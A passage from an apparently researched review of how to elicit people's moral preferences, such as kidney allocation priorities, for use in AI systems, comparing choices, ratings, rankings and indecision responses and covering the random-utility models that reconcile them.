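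The usual assumption that people decline to choose only when the options are about equally good probably doesn't hold for everyone. In the median case, though, Max-U gave each new answer a probability of about 44%, compared with 43% for Min-δ and 41% for the standard model. With only 20 answers per person, differences this small can't reliably show why a particular person chose the coin flip.

Forced answers reveal even less about when people waver. The team fitted the same models to another 132 people who could not choose to flip a coin. Min-δ and Max-δ predicted their answers equally well, even though one assumes that people waver over similar patients and the other that they waver over very different ones. Both models beat the standard one in this group, which McElfresh and colleagues took as a sign that the two models describe decisions better. But they may have done better because they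 count the gap between the patients twice. The team limited how large the weights on the features could be, so counting the gap twice made it easier to fit very consistent choosers.

### Moral concerns that single cases can't reveal

Flanigan and Si prove that concerns about a whole rule wouldn't show up even if people could report every hesitation. These concerns include *egalitarianism* (nobody should end up with too little), *proportionality* (each group should get its proper share) and *equal treatment* (cases that differ only in, say, a patient's race should have the same outcome).

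Their simplest example has two identical goods and two people. Suppose a hospital has two courses of a drug for patients P and Q, and Ana, an egalitarian, wants each of them to get one. When a researcher asks who should get the first course, her answer depends on who gets the second. She would pick P if Q gets it, and Q if P gets it. The two possibilities cancel out, so her egalitarianism doesn't influence her answer.

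Now suppose P is a relative, and Ana gives a weight of 0.99 to equality and 0.01 to family. Only family can affect her answers, so she leans towards P for both courses. A system that learns from these answers will put all the weight on family and give P both courses. The rule she wants, one course each, scores 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995 by her own values. The rule the system learns scores 0.01, and the worst possible rule scores 0. Asking more pairwise questions doesn't help, because such answers don't identify the weight she gives to equality.

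Other concerns influence the answers in a misleading way. Suppose P and Q are groups of patients, and Ana wants P to get 55% of the drug because it contains 55% of the patients. Flanigan and Si score a rule by squaring the difference between each group's share and its target, adding the squares and negating the sum.

| Who gets the two courses | Score |
|---|---|
| One each | −(0.05² + 0.05²) = −0.005 |
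| Both to P | −(0.45² + 0.45²) = −0.405 |
| Both to Q | −(0.55² + 0.55²) = −0.605 |

If Q gets the other course, giving this one to P improves the score by 0.600. If P gets the other course, giving this one to Q improves it by 0.400. Ana weighs the two possibilities equally, so she leans slightly towards P for each course. The system then gives both courses to P, although she wanted P and Q to get one each.

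These results are mathematically proven, but the proofs assume that a person considers every way of treating the other patients and gives no special weight to the most likely one. A real respondent may believe that hospitals usually neglect group Q and pick Q to make up for it. Her concern would then affect her answers, but a researcher could easily mistake it for favouritism towards Q.

Asking people about whole rules avoids the problem. Bigman and Gray did this when they asked how to program cars. People can also state their priorities in writing.

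### Does reporting indecision save questions?

Flanigan and Si tested this in simulations, where a computer generated the answers from invented moral weights. A learning program presented pairs of patients, each described by five features, and estimated the weights from the answers about which patient should get priority. They repeated this with 40 sets of weights and measured the error in the estimates on a scale from 0 to 2.

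The simulated people first had to choose even when undecided. Some chose at random, some went by the feature most important to them, and some favoured the patient most like themselves. The error in the weights was 14% to 24% of the maximum. The resulting decisions were still good on average, losing at most 2.6% of the value at stake, but in the worst cases they lost 17% to 39%. Favouring similar patients did the most damage because it consistently pushed the weights in one direction.

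Letting people report indecision made learning much faster. With both thresholds at 0.4, the error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. After 100 questions it was 0.014, compared with 0.16 when people always chose, even though their choices fit the learning program's assumptions exactly. Discarding the undecided answers raised the error further, to 0.34.

An undecided answer helps because it sets both an upper and a lower limit on the weights. If Ana picks the sicker patient over one who has waited longer, a researcher might learn only that sickness has between 55% and 100% of the weight. If she says she is undecided, the researcher might learn that it has between 45% and 55%. A matching task provides similar information, but Ana would have to produce a number.

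The advantage disappeared when the thresholds were so high that the simulated people were undecided about most pairs. It may also be smaller in real surveys, because real people might say "undecided" to avoid the effort of thinking, whereas the simulated people reported their indecision accurately. The program also picked the most informative question each time, and a survey with randomly chosen pairs would gain less from the extra answers.

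The program learned hardly anything more from separate answers for indifference and conflict than from a single "undecided". The distinction could still matter for a hospital. If people are indifferent between two patients, the hospital can use whichever rule is simplest, but if they are in conflict, either choice overrides something they care about, and it may be better to leave the decision to a doctor.

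## How much of the disagreement is noise, and which format is least noisy?

People sometimes change their answer when they get the same moral question twice in the same format, so part of the disagreement between formats is noise, and on hard questions a large part is. When people choose between the same two kidney patients twice, they contradict themselves roughly one time in five. The least noisy format for moral questions is less clear, because the most detailed comparison of scores and pairwise choices used tasks such as judging the size of circles.

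Suppose 100 people choose between "sickest first" and "longest wait", and 15 switch when they choose again a week later. The same people then rate both rules, and 17 give the higher rating to the rule they didn't choose. A researcher can't attribute all 17 reversals to the change of format, because 15 people switched when the format stayed the same. If 40 people had reversed, the extra 25 would point to an effect of the format. With only 100 people, the true rate of switching between repeated choices could be anywhere from about 9% to 23%, so an excess of a few points means little.

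She should repeat the ratings too, because they have their own error rate. If a share f of people switch when they repeat one format and a share g switch when they repeat the other, random error alone should make the two formats disagree in a share

D = ½ × [1 − √((1 − 2f)(1 − 2g))]

If f is 15% and g is 25%, D is about 20%. The formula assumes that there are no ties, that errors are independent and that everyone is equally likely to make them.

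### Ratings a week apart

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, to rate six dilemmas in which one person would have to die so that five could live. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"). People rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed to make the dilemmas harder to recognise.

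The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.66. People changed 49% of their ratings, by 1.9 points on average, and 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. Another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. 54% of people crossed the midpoint on at least one dilemma, so the crossings did not come from a few careless respondents.

A repeat correlation of 0.66 also limits how well ratings can agree with any other format. If two formats measured the same view and each had a repeat correlation of 0.66, they would correlate with each other at about 0.66. A correlation of 0.6 between them would then be little evidence that the format mattered.

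These dilemmas are deliberately difficult, but other moral questions produce similar figures. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite test-retest correlations between 0.46 and 0.82 for a questionnaire on general moral principles.

Some people might have changed their ratings for good reasons after thinking about the dilemmas. To test this, the researchers brought 241 of them back for a third round. People who had been persuaded should have kept their new view, but those who had crossed the midpoint had about five times the odds of crossing it again. Only 16% said they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking or talking about it, and they made about a sixth of the changed ratings. Most of the changes therefore look like wavering.

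Wavering on this scale can't explain the gap between matching and choice in the killing experiments. Random errors pull a majority towards 50%, but people would have had to choose almost at random for errors to turn the 86% in matching into the 54% in choice. With the cancer programmes, the share crossed 50%, which errors can't cause if they are equally common on both sides.

### The same kidney patients, up to twenty times

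People also change their pairwise choices, mostly when the decision is close. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) invited people to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of kidney patients. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. In the larger of two studies, which analysed 52 people, each of these six pairs appeared twice per session.

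Three of the six pairs were easy, with more than 99% of answers favouring the same patient, and the other three split opinion. On average, people picked the patient they usually picked for that pair at least 99% of the time when the pair was easy and 86% to 88% of the time when it was controversial. In the smaller study, with 19 people, the figure was 90% to 95% for the pairs meant to be controversial, though only one of them really divided people.

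These percentages make people look more consistent than they are. Someone who tossed a coin 20 times would still score about 59% on average, because her "usual" patient is whichever one came up more often. Someone who picks the same patient 16 times out of 20 scores 80%, yet two of her answers picked at random would differ about a third of the time. For the controversial pairs, the averages and spreads that Boerstler and colleagues report imply that two answers from the same person would differ roughly 17% to 21% of the time. Researchers comparing formats on pairs this difficult should expect at least that much disagreement from the choices alone.

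Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of inconsistent answers. Participants had to confirm every choice, and they went back to change fewer than 2% of them. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For one pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. Complicated pairs didn't necessarily cause trouble either, since one easy pair differed in all five features and still scored 99%.

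The best predictor of consistency was how close the decision was for that person. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature and used the weights to score both patients. People were more consistent when the scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.43 for the controversial pairs). This test is partly circular, because the estimates used the repeated pairs too, and someone who wavers on a pair will seem to find it close. But Keswani, Cousins and colleagues still found the link in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), where they estimated the weights from other pairs.

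### Changing views or random error?

If Ana picks the sicker patient on Monday and the other one on Friday, she may have made a random error or she may now care more about waiting time. We can't tell which from her two answers alone. Keswani and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by studying 404 people who completed three to five sessions, again with 60 pairs per session and six repeated pairs. The patients now differed in up to eight features. Depending on the pair, people departed from their usual choice in 6% to 20% of answers.

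Besides checking the repeated pairs, the team fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. It then had the models from two sessions predict choices for the same 10,000 random pairs and measured how well they agreed:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If Ana's Monday and Friday models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, her model stability is 0.6. Someone who makes random errors around fixed views should answer repeated pairs inconsistently but have similar models each time, while someone whose priorities change should have different models. Splitting people at the median on both response consistency and model stability gives four groups.

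| | Models more similar | Models less similar |
|---|---|---|
| **Steadier on repeated pairs** | 147 people | 49 people |
| **Less steady on repeated pairs** | 55 people | 153 people |

The 55 people who wavered on repeated pairs but whose models stayed similar best fit random error. Among those who were steadier, the models tended to rely on fewer features in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have tired and stopped reading the other features. The 153 people in the last group considerably changed how much importance they gave to different features, and they answered faster than the 55.

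Some of the 153 may not have changed their moral views. A model fitted to 60 answers is imprecise, so random errors can make two sessions look different even when the person's priorities stay the same. Boerstler and colleagues simulated respondents who followed one fixed rule perfectly, and models fitted to different sessions still agreed on only 89% of pairs, compared with 80% for real people. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, which is better evidence of changing views, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

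The same imprecision probably makes people look less consistent than they are in one of Boerstler's more surprising results. Models of the same person in different sessions agreed on 80% of pairs, hardly more than the 73% for models of different people. Each model in the first comparison used only one session's answers, while each model in the second used all of a person's sessions and was therefore more precise.

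Random error and changing views harm a fitted model in different ways. If Ana randomly departs from her settled view in 10% of her answers, even a perfect model of that view will mispredict 10% of them, whether she answers this month or next. More answers will still improve the estimate of her view. If her priorities change instead, her old answers become misleading, and the model's errors should increase over time.

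Keswani and colleagues found some evidence of both. Models of individuals made errors 16 percentage points more often for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. For the unsteady group, errors also increased with the number of questions since the model was fitted, and the increase was clear in three of four tests. Either changing priorities or growing fatigue would explain this increase.

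Researchers should give more weight to Ana's recent answers if they think she has reached a more considered view, but not if they think she is tired. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone can't show why someone's answers changed.

Giving a model a measure of how consistent people are doesn't make it much more accurate. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, added such a measure to models of kidney choices collected by the same Duke University research group. Accuracy rose in four of six tests and fell in two, and it never changed by more than 0.7 percentage points.

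### Are comparisons more precise than scores?

A score can contain more information than a comparison. A choice between two options gives at most one bit of information, while a score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible answers and can give up to 6.7 bits. Researchers can also turn scores into comparisons by checking which is higher, but they can't turn a single comparison into scores. This doesn't mean that asking for scores is always at least as good as asking for comparisons.

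*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested that conclusion in seven experiments, none of them about morality. Each experiment randomly assigned 100 online workers to either a scoring or a comparing version of the same task. The researchers turned the scores into comparisons and counted how many were wrong. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) revised some of the figures, and the table uses the revised ones.

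| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising lines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
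| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing items was faster than scoring them in all seven tasks and produced fewer errors in six. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by first scoring each one. If they did, direct comparisons would contain the same errors as comparisons made from scores.

The time saving may be smaller than it looks. The comparison version presented the items in pairs, so it may have required only half as many answers. In that case, each comparison took about as long as scoring one item, or slightly longer.

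The last two tasks have no correct answers, so Shah and colleagues counted disagreement between workers as error. That would be a poor measure of noise in a moral survey, because people who disagree about whether the youngest patient should go first may all be reporting their views accurately. To measure noise in moral answers, researchers need to ask the same person the same question more than once.

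### When the extra information is worth the extra noise

Shah and colleagues also worked out which format gives better estimates once researchers combine many answers. They assume that every option has a true value. A score is that value plus a random error with standard deviation s. In a comparison, the person sees the difference between two values plus a random error with standard deviation c, and reports only which option seems better. If people give n answers in total, spread evenly over d options, the average squared error in the estimated values is

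- **Scores:** s² × d/n
- **Comparisons:** K × c² × d/n

Comparisons are better when s²/c² is greater than K, which depends on how far apart the options are relative to c. Shah and colleagues prove that, with enough answers, K stays within limits that don't depend on n or d, so a larger survey or a longer list of options doesn't generally change which format is better.

The proof leaves the value of K very uncertain. In the 2014 version, the upper limit is never below 80, so the theorem guarantees an advantage for comparisons only if the error variance of scores is more than 80 times that of comparisons. A standard approximation, which is more useful in practice, gives a K of about 0.8 for many options of nearly equal value, so comparisons have the advantage as long as c² is less than about 1.3 times s².

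If people compared two options by scoring each in their head and subtracting, the errors in the two scores would add up and c² would be twice s², so scoring would be the better format. Comparing is worthwhile only if it is easier than scoring the two options separately. K also rises when options are far apart, because a comparison that everyone answers the same way shows which option is better but very little about how much better.

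The researchers checked the theory on three of the tasks by combining answers from five workers at a time. Comparisons recovered the correct order better in all three. For piano notes, the correlation with the true order was 0.51 for comparisons and 0.30 for scores. Comparisons also gave better estimates of the values for piano notes and distances, while scores were very slightly better for spelling mistakes, where the two formats had similar error rates. The result for distances is doubtful because the revised paper reports an error rate of 20% for scores instead of the original 46%, but leaves the combined results unchanged.

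Shah and colleagues advise trying both formats on a few questions with known answers before choosing one. A moral survey has no known answers, but researchers could run a pilot in which some people rate the kidney rules twice and others compare them twice.

### Consistency and effort in a health survey

*A Think Aloud Study Comparing the Validity and Acceptability of Discrete Choice* (Whitty, Walker and colleagues, 2014), a small Australian study, came close to such a pilot. In it, 24 university staff and students decided which health technologies deserved funding and talked through their reasoning. In one task they chose between two technologies, and in the other they saw one technology and picked the most and least important of its seven features. Each task included one repeated question.

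In the pairwise task, 22 of the 24 people (92%) repeated their answer, but only 10 (42%) did so in the best-and-worst task. Someone answering at random has a 1 in 2 chance of repeating a pairwise choice, but only a 1 in 42 chance of repeating both their best and worst picks from seven features. Correcting for chance with the formula for model stability gives 0.83 for pairwise choice and 0.40 for best-and-worst picks. Pairwise choice is still more consistent, but one repeated question and 24 people are too little data to show by how much. People may also have remembered their first answer, since they gave both in the same interview.

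Three quarters of the participants preferred the pairwise task because they could compare whole technologies. Some found it hard to name a "least important" feature when every feature seemed important. But some who preferred best-and-worst picks found them less ethically troubling, because they didn't have to accept a bad feature as part of a package. So the more consistent format was not easier for everyone.

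People also drop out of long surveys, which can make the public look more consistent than it is. Only 29 of the 82 people recruited for Boerstler's larger study answered all 600 questions. In Keswani's study, 132 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed all five sessions, which lasted about 22 minutes each. Both studies used only pairwise choices, so they don't show whether ratings or rankings would have kept more people.

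### Letting a program choose the next question

*Active learning* tries to reduce the number of questions by choosing each one based on earlier answers. Suppose a program is estimating how much weight Ana gives to sickness compared with waiting time. If she picks a much sicker patient over one who has waited slightly longer, another pair like that would add little information. The program instead chooses a pair for which it can't predict her answer, so that her choice rules out many of the remaining possible weights.

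This strategy produces many close decisions, which people make least consistently. It also relies on a model of how the person decides. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani and colleagues tested what happens when that model is wrong. They simulated respondents and compared two active-learning methods with random questions, using up to 50 questions per respondent.

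The programs assumed that people add up weighted features, so that each extra year of waiting always counts the same. Some simulated respondents used if-then rules instead, such as giving priority to patients over 50 regardless of their exact age. With few features, active learning did no better than random questions for these respondents, and sometimes did worse. With many features, the better of the two methods had only a marginal advantage. Active learning also helped less when respondents used information that the programs didn't have, or when they combined features, for instance by caring more about dependents if the patient was young.

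A wrong model affects the choice of questions as well as the final estimate. If Ana ignores waiting time until it passes five years, a program that assumes she gives every year of waiting the same weight may keep choosing pairs that are close under its model but easy for her. The interviews about kidney decisions suggest that such nonlinear rules are common.

Changing views caused similar trouble. When patients had ten features and simulated respondents switched to entirely new priorities after 20 or 30 questions, both methods did no better than random questions afterwards, and sometimes worse, because they had chosen their questions using answers that no longer applied. When patients had five features, the better method recovered and overtook random questions within about 20 more questions.

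Active learning had almost no advantage over random questions when respondents' priorities fluctuated from one question to the next. Ordinary random error did much less harm. If respondents had fixed priorities but made more mistakes on close decisions, the better active learning method still outperformed random questions, even with a lot of noise.

Researchers who use active learning can check their model by including some random pairs in the survey and repeating a few of them. If the model mispredicts the random pairs much more often than people contradict themselves on the repeats, noise doesn't explain all of its errors. The model may need more answers, or it may be wrong about how people decide.

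## How do random-utility models convert each format into a common estimate?

Random-utility models assume that each option has a fixed value for a person, and that each of the person's answers reflects this value plus random noise. A researcher can then calculate how likely each possible choice, ranking or rating is for a given set of values. She estimates the values by finding the set that makes the collected answers most likely, a method called *maximum likelihood*. If one set of values explains the answers in every format, she has a common estimate. She can't calculate these likelihoods for written reasons without interpreting them first.

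### From one value to five kinds of answer

In these models, the latent utility of option x at the moment of answering is

u(x) = v(x) + e(x)

Here v(x) is the fixed value and e(x) is the noise. Suppose v is 1 for youngest first (A), 0.5 for sickest first (B) and 0 for longest wait (C), and that everyone shares these values, though real people would not. The noise represents whatever influenced a person's choice that the researcher can't see, so it needn't come from carelessness. Siikamaki (2001), in *Valuing Benefits of Finnish Forest Biodiversity Conservation*, points out that the choice may not be random at all for the person making it.

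In a pairwise choice, a person picks A over B when u(A) is greater than u(B). How often this happens depends on the shape of the noise. In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone assumed a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. *Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading* (2014) describes Thurstone's model as a process in which the judge draws a random value for each item, centred on its true quality, and orders the pair by the two draws. If the noise on each option has standard deviation s, the difference between two draws has standard deviation s√2, so

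P(A over B) = Φ([v(A) − v(B)] / (s√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The Bradley-Terry model of 1952 uses the logistic function, F(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), instead:

P(A over B) = F(v(A) − v(B)) = exp(v(A)) / [exp(v(A)) + exp(v(B))]

This gives a probability of 0.62 for A over B and 0.73 for A over C. Thurstone's model gives 0.61 and 0.71 if the total noise in a comparison is the same, so the choice of model usually matters little for pairs.

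The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. It assumes that people pick the best option first, then the best of those left:

P(A, B, C) = exp(v(A)) / [exp(v(A)) + exp(v(B)) + exp(v(C))] × exp(v(B)) / [exp(v(B)) + exp(v(C))]

With the kidney values, this is 0.506 × 0.622 = 0.315. For a partial ranking, such as the parents' picks of the best and worst qualities in a child, the researcher adds the probabilities of all the full rankings that fit it.

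For ratings, the models place thresholds along the scale of u. A person calls a rule "fair" if her u for it lies between the threshold below "fair" and the one above. If t(k) is the upper threshold of category k and s is the noise scale,

P(category k) = F([t(k) − v] / s) − F([t(k−1) − v] / s)

This is an *ordered logit* when F is the logistic function and an *ordered probit* when F is Φ. With a single threshold at 1 and s = 1, the probabilities that A, B and C are rated above the threshold in an ordered logit are 0.50, 0.38 and 0.27.

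*Integrating Rankings into Quantized Scores in Peer Review* (2022) uses a simpler model in which reviewers round a latent score to the nearest whole number, so the thresholds are equally spaced. Estimating the thresholds avoids that assumption but doesn't solve the relabelling problem.

In a matching task, the answer should make the two values of v equal. Suppose a patient's claim to a kidney is

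v = 0.6 × severity + 0.2 × years waited

If one patient is one step higher in severity, the other must have waited y years longer to offset the difference, where 0.2y = 0.6, so y = 3. Real answers will scatter around 3, and a researcher can model the scatter with a normal distribution.

### Models that allow ties

When people may answer "equal", the simplest approach adds a threshold τ to the comparison. People choose A only if u(A) exceeds u(B) by more than τ, choose B only if the reverse is true, and otherwise call it a tie. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, shows that with logistic noise this is the Rao-Kupper model:

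- **A over B:** F(v(A) − v(B) − τ)
- **B over A:** F(v(B) − v(A) − τ)
- **Tie:** whatever probability is left

With τ = 0.5, people choose A over B with probability 0.50, choose B with probability 0.27 and report a tie with probability 0.23. With normal noise, this is the Glenn-David model.

Davidson's model instead treats the tie as a third option. The tie has weight ν × exp([v(A) + v(B)] / 2), and rules A and B have weights exp(v(A)) and exp(v(B)). With ν = 0.65, the probabilities are 0.47 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.24 for a tie.

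These numbers are similar, but the models give different results when a researcher discards the ties. Under Davidson's model, A gets 62% of the remaining answers, the same share as under Bradley-Terry. Under Rao-Kupper, A gets 65%, so discarding ties makes the preference look stronger than it is.

The kidney study that let people flip a coin offers a small test of the Davidson and Rao-Kupper models. In its first pair, 86% of those who could flip the coin but didn't favoured the same patient, compared with 63% of the group that had to choose. If both groups held the same values, Davidson's model would predict nearly equal shares, while Rao-Kupper would predict between 71% and 86% for the group that had to choose. The observed 63% is lower still, but with about 60 people in each group, the remaining difference could be chance.

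Both models also assume that ties depend only on how close the two values are. Data analysed by Cattelan cast doubt on this. In Vienna, 303 students said which of two foreign universities they would rather attend for a semester, or that they had no preference. The estimated values of Milan and Barcelona were close, and those of St. Gallen and Barcelona even closer. Yet 22% of students had no preference in the first pair and only 8% in the second. A model with a single threshold predicts about 12% for both. Cattelan notes that researchers can let the threshold vary with the options, which would fit such data better but wouldn't explain why people find some pairs harder to separate.

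The treatment of ties made little difference to the estimated values in this example. London's value was 0.98 above Stockholm's when Cattelan gave each university half of the undecided answers, and 1.00 above in the threshold model.

### The noise differs between models

Thurstone's model of pairwise comparisons and the ordered probit model of ratings can describe the same person with the same noise. If the noise on each option is normal, then it is normal both for a single rating and for the difference between two options.

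Bradley-Terry and the ordered logit don't fit together in this way. Bradley-Terry assumes that the difference between two options has logistic noise, which is usually achieved by giving each option noise from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail towards high values. But the ordered logit gives each option logistic noise. Someone who followed both models would have one kind of noise when rating a rule and another when comparing it with another rule.

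If the Gumbel noise also applied to ratings, A, B and C would be above the threshold with probabilities 0.63, 0.45 and 0.31, instead of 0.50, 0.38 and 0.27. Adjusting the threshold and the noise scale removes most of this gap, so the mismatch will rarely change which rule ranks first. Still, using normal noise for both formats is an easy way to avoid the mismatch.

Because the noise is lopsided, the probabilities of different rankings depend on whether people start with the best rule or the worst. C comes last with probability 0.54 if people start with the best, but 0.51 if they start with the worst and work upwards, with the probability of picking a rule as worst proportional to exp(−v). Both versions use the same values and give the same probabilities for every pair.

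Francis, Dittrich and Hatzinger (2010), in *Modeling Heterogeneity in Ranked Responses by Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood*, consider this inconsistency a disadvantage of the stepwise approach. They assume instead that people mentally compare every pair and repeat the comparisons until the answers contain no circle. The table shows all three models' predictions for the kidney rules.

| Order | Best first | Worst first | Consistent pairs |
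|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.315 | 0.315 | 0.358 |
| A, C, B | 0.191 | 0.225 | 0.217 |
| B, A, C | 0.225 | 0.191 | 0.217 |
| B, C, A | 0.083 | 0.116 | 0.080 |
| C, A, B | 0.116 | 0.083 | 0.080 |
| C, B, A | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.048 |
| **C last** | **0.54** | **0.51** | **0.57** |

Researchers sometimes split each ranking into pairs and fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. If people rank by comparing pairs and keeping only consistent answers, this exaggerates their preferences, because a ranking leaves out the circular answers that noise would otherwise produce. The model would estimate the gap between A and B at about 0.66 instead of 0.5. If people instead pick the best item first, then the best of the rest, the estimates would be right but would look too certain, because the three pairs from one ranking aren't independent answers.

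Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by telling people whether to start ranking from the top or the bottom. *Estimation of Stated Preferences from Incomplete Rankings* describes dependence on direction as a drawback of stepwise models, but uses one because it can handle rankings whose middle is unknown.

### What the conversions assume

Like decoys, near-copies can violate the Plackett-Luce model's assumption of independence from other options. Suppose a hospital adds a rule that is almost identical to "youngest first" but counts age in months instead of years. One would expect the new rule to take its support from "youngest first". The model predicts that it will also take support from the other rules, reducing the share of people who rank "sickest first" at the top from 31% to 20%. Models that allow correlated noise on similar options can avoid this mistake.

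Most of these models also assume that every option has the same amount of noise. Thurstone's general model doesn't, as the formula in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) shows. It gives each option its own standard deviation:

P(A over C) = Φ([v(A) − v(C)] / √(s(A)² + s(C)²))

Suppose judgments of A have a standard deviation of 3, while judgments of the other rules have a standard deviation of 1. People then choose A over C with probability 0.62 and B over C with probability 0.64. A researcher who assumed equal noise and compared each rule only with C would therefore rank B above A, even though A has the higher value.

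Noise can also differ between formats, as Shah and colleagues found when they compared scores with pairwise choices. Models of answers to moral questions should therefore give each format its own noise scale.

Rating models usually assume that everyone has the same thresholds. Cattelan describes models that relax this by letting thresholds depend on a respondent's characteristics and vary randomly between people. Even these models can't distinguish a strict rater from one who values every rule less. If Ben's thresholds are all one point higher than Ana's, he gives the same ratings as someone with Ana's thresholds who values every rule one point less. His choices between rules don't help either, because they would stay the same if he valued every rule more or less by the same amount.

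All the conversions assume that each option has a single score, v. Flanigan and Si prove that standard random-utility models correspond to a special case of their own model. In that case, a person can judge each decision without considering the others, all her reasons reduce to one difference in score, and any conflict she feels is modeled as noise.

### Why choices don't show how large a preference is

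Choices reveal differences in v only relative to the noise. With a noise scale σ, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(A over B) = F([v(A) − v(B)] / σ)

Doubling every value v and the noise scale σ leaves the probability of each answer unchanged. For example, values of 1, 0.5 and 0 with σ = 1 give the same probabilities as values of 2, 1 and 0 with σ = 2. Researchers therefore can't determine the size of v from the answers alone, however many people they ask. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* explains that they usually deal with this by setting σ to 1.

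Setting σ to 1 is harmless within one dataset but misleading when researchers compare two. Suppose 73% of patients and 88% of doctors choose rule A over rule C. The estimated gap between the rules is then 1 for the patients and 2 for the doctors. The doctors may care twice as much about the difference, or answer with half as much noise, perhaps because they know the subject better. Researchers can't tell which by collecting more choices from either group.

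A researcher can make the unit easier to understand by defining it by how often people prefer one option to another. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), which combines ratings and pairwise choices of compressed videos, sets the noise so that a one-unit difference means 75% of viewers prefer the better video. But the unit still measures how reliably people tell two options apart, not how much the difference matters to them.

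Ratios between differences don't have this problem because σ cancels out. In the kidney example, the gap between A and B is half the gap between A and C under any noise scale. Likewise, dividing the weight on severity by the weight on waiting gives three years per step of severity. A researcher can compare this figure directly with people's answers in a matching task.

### Testing whether two formats share the same values

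The economists Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere used this fact in 1993 to test whether two sets of choices reflect the same preferences and differ only in noise. *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives' names influence stated choice outputs?* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) sets out the procedure in detail. The procedure uses the *log-likelihood*, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to people's actual answers. A higher log-likelihood means a better fit.

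1. Fit a separate model to each dataset and add up the two log-likelihoods.
2. Fit one model to both datasets, with the same values but a free noise scale for the second. Double the resulting loss in log-likelihood and compare it with a chi-squared distribution. If the loss is too large to be chance, the datasets don't share the same values.
3. If they pass, fit the model again with equal noise scales. A large further loss means that one dataset is noisier than the other.

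The degrees of freedom in each comparison are the number of parameters that the restriction removes.

The same steps work for a choice and a rating. To fit both formats at once, the researcher adds their log-likelihoods:

log L = sum over choices of log P(choice) + sum over ratings of log P(rating)

Both parts use the same v for each rule. The ratings also have their own thresholds and noise scale.

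Suppose a survey finds that 62% of respondents choose rule A over rule B, 62% choose B over C, and 73% choose A over C. The survey also asks whether each rule is fair, and each of the six questions goes to a separate group of 400 people. Here are three invented results for the ratings.

| Result | A rated fair | B rated fair | C rated fair | Shared values, free noise: test statistic | Equal noise as well: test statistic |
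|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 27% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 44% | 38% | about 0 | about 9 |
| 3 | 38% | 50% | 27% | about 32 | not tested |

Each restriction removes one parameter, so a statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the first result, the ratings fit the same values and the same noise scale as the choices. In the second, they fit the same values with twice as much noise, which pulls the three percentages closer together. In the third, no noise scale can make the same values fit both formats, because people choose A over B but more of them rate B as fair than rate A as fair.

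Changing the noise scale can change the size of a difference but not its direction. It therefore can't reconcile the choices and matching answers about the cancer programmes, where the majority preference reversed between formats. For the killings, the majority preference stayed the same, so a shared value could fit both formats, but under a simple normal model the choices would need about 11 times as much noise as the matching answers.

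For the same reason, the test needs at least three options, or options with at least two features. Two options have only one difference in value, so if two datasets rank them in the same order, some noise scale will always make the datasets consistent.

### Passing the test is weak evidence in small surveys

Siikamaki applied this approach to two formats in a survey about protecting Finnish forests. One random group said yes or no to paying a given tax for a conservation programme. The other rated four options, including no new protection, from 0 to 10. Siikamaki turned these ratings into rankings and dropped people with ties or missing answers, which left 270 of the 391 usable replies.

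Whether the two formats agreed depended on how much of the ranking Siikamaki used. The table gives the statistics for testing whether the formats share the same values when their noise scales can differ. The second column is for models in which everyone has the same preferences, and the third is for models in which preferences vary between people. At the 1% level Siikamaki used, shared values are rejected above 11.3, except in the last two rows of the third column, where the cutoff is 18.5.

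| Part of the ranking | Same preferences for everyone | Preferences differ |
|---|---|---|
| Top programme only | 0.06 | 2.3 |
| Top two programmes | 6.3 | 112 |
| Full order | 38 | 77 |

When Siikamaki used only each person's top-ranked programme, the rankings contained too little information to estimate any programme's value reliably, so the formats' apparent near-perfect agreement is weak evidence that they are equivalent. With the top two programmes, a model that assumes everyone has the same preferences also passed the test of agreement, although the rankings alone implied that people would pay $156 a year for the smallest programme and the payment questions implied $73. Because the test can miss a twofold difference, passing it doesn't establish equivalence. When Siikamaki allowed preferences to differ between people, the data from the top two programmes no longer passed.

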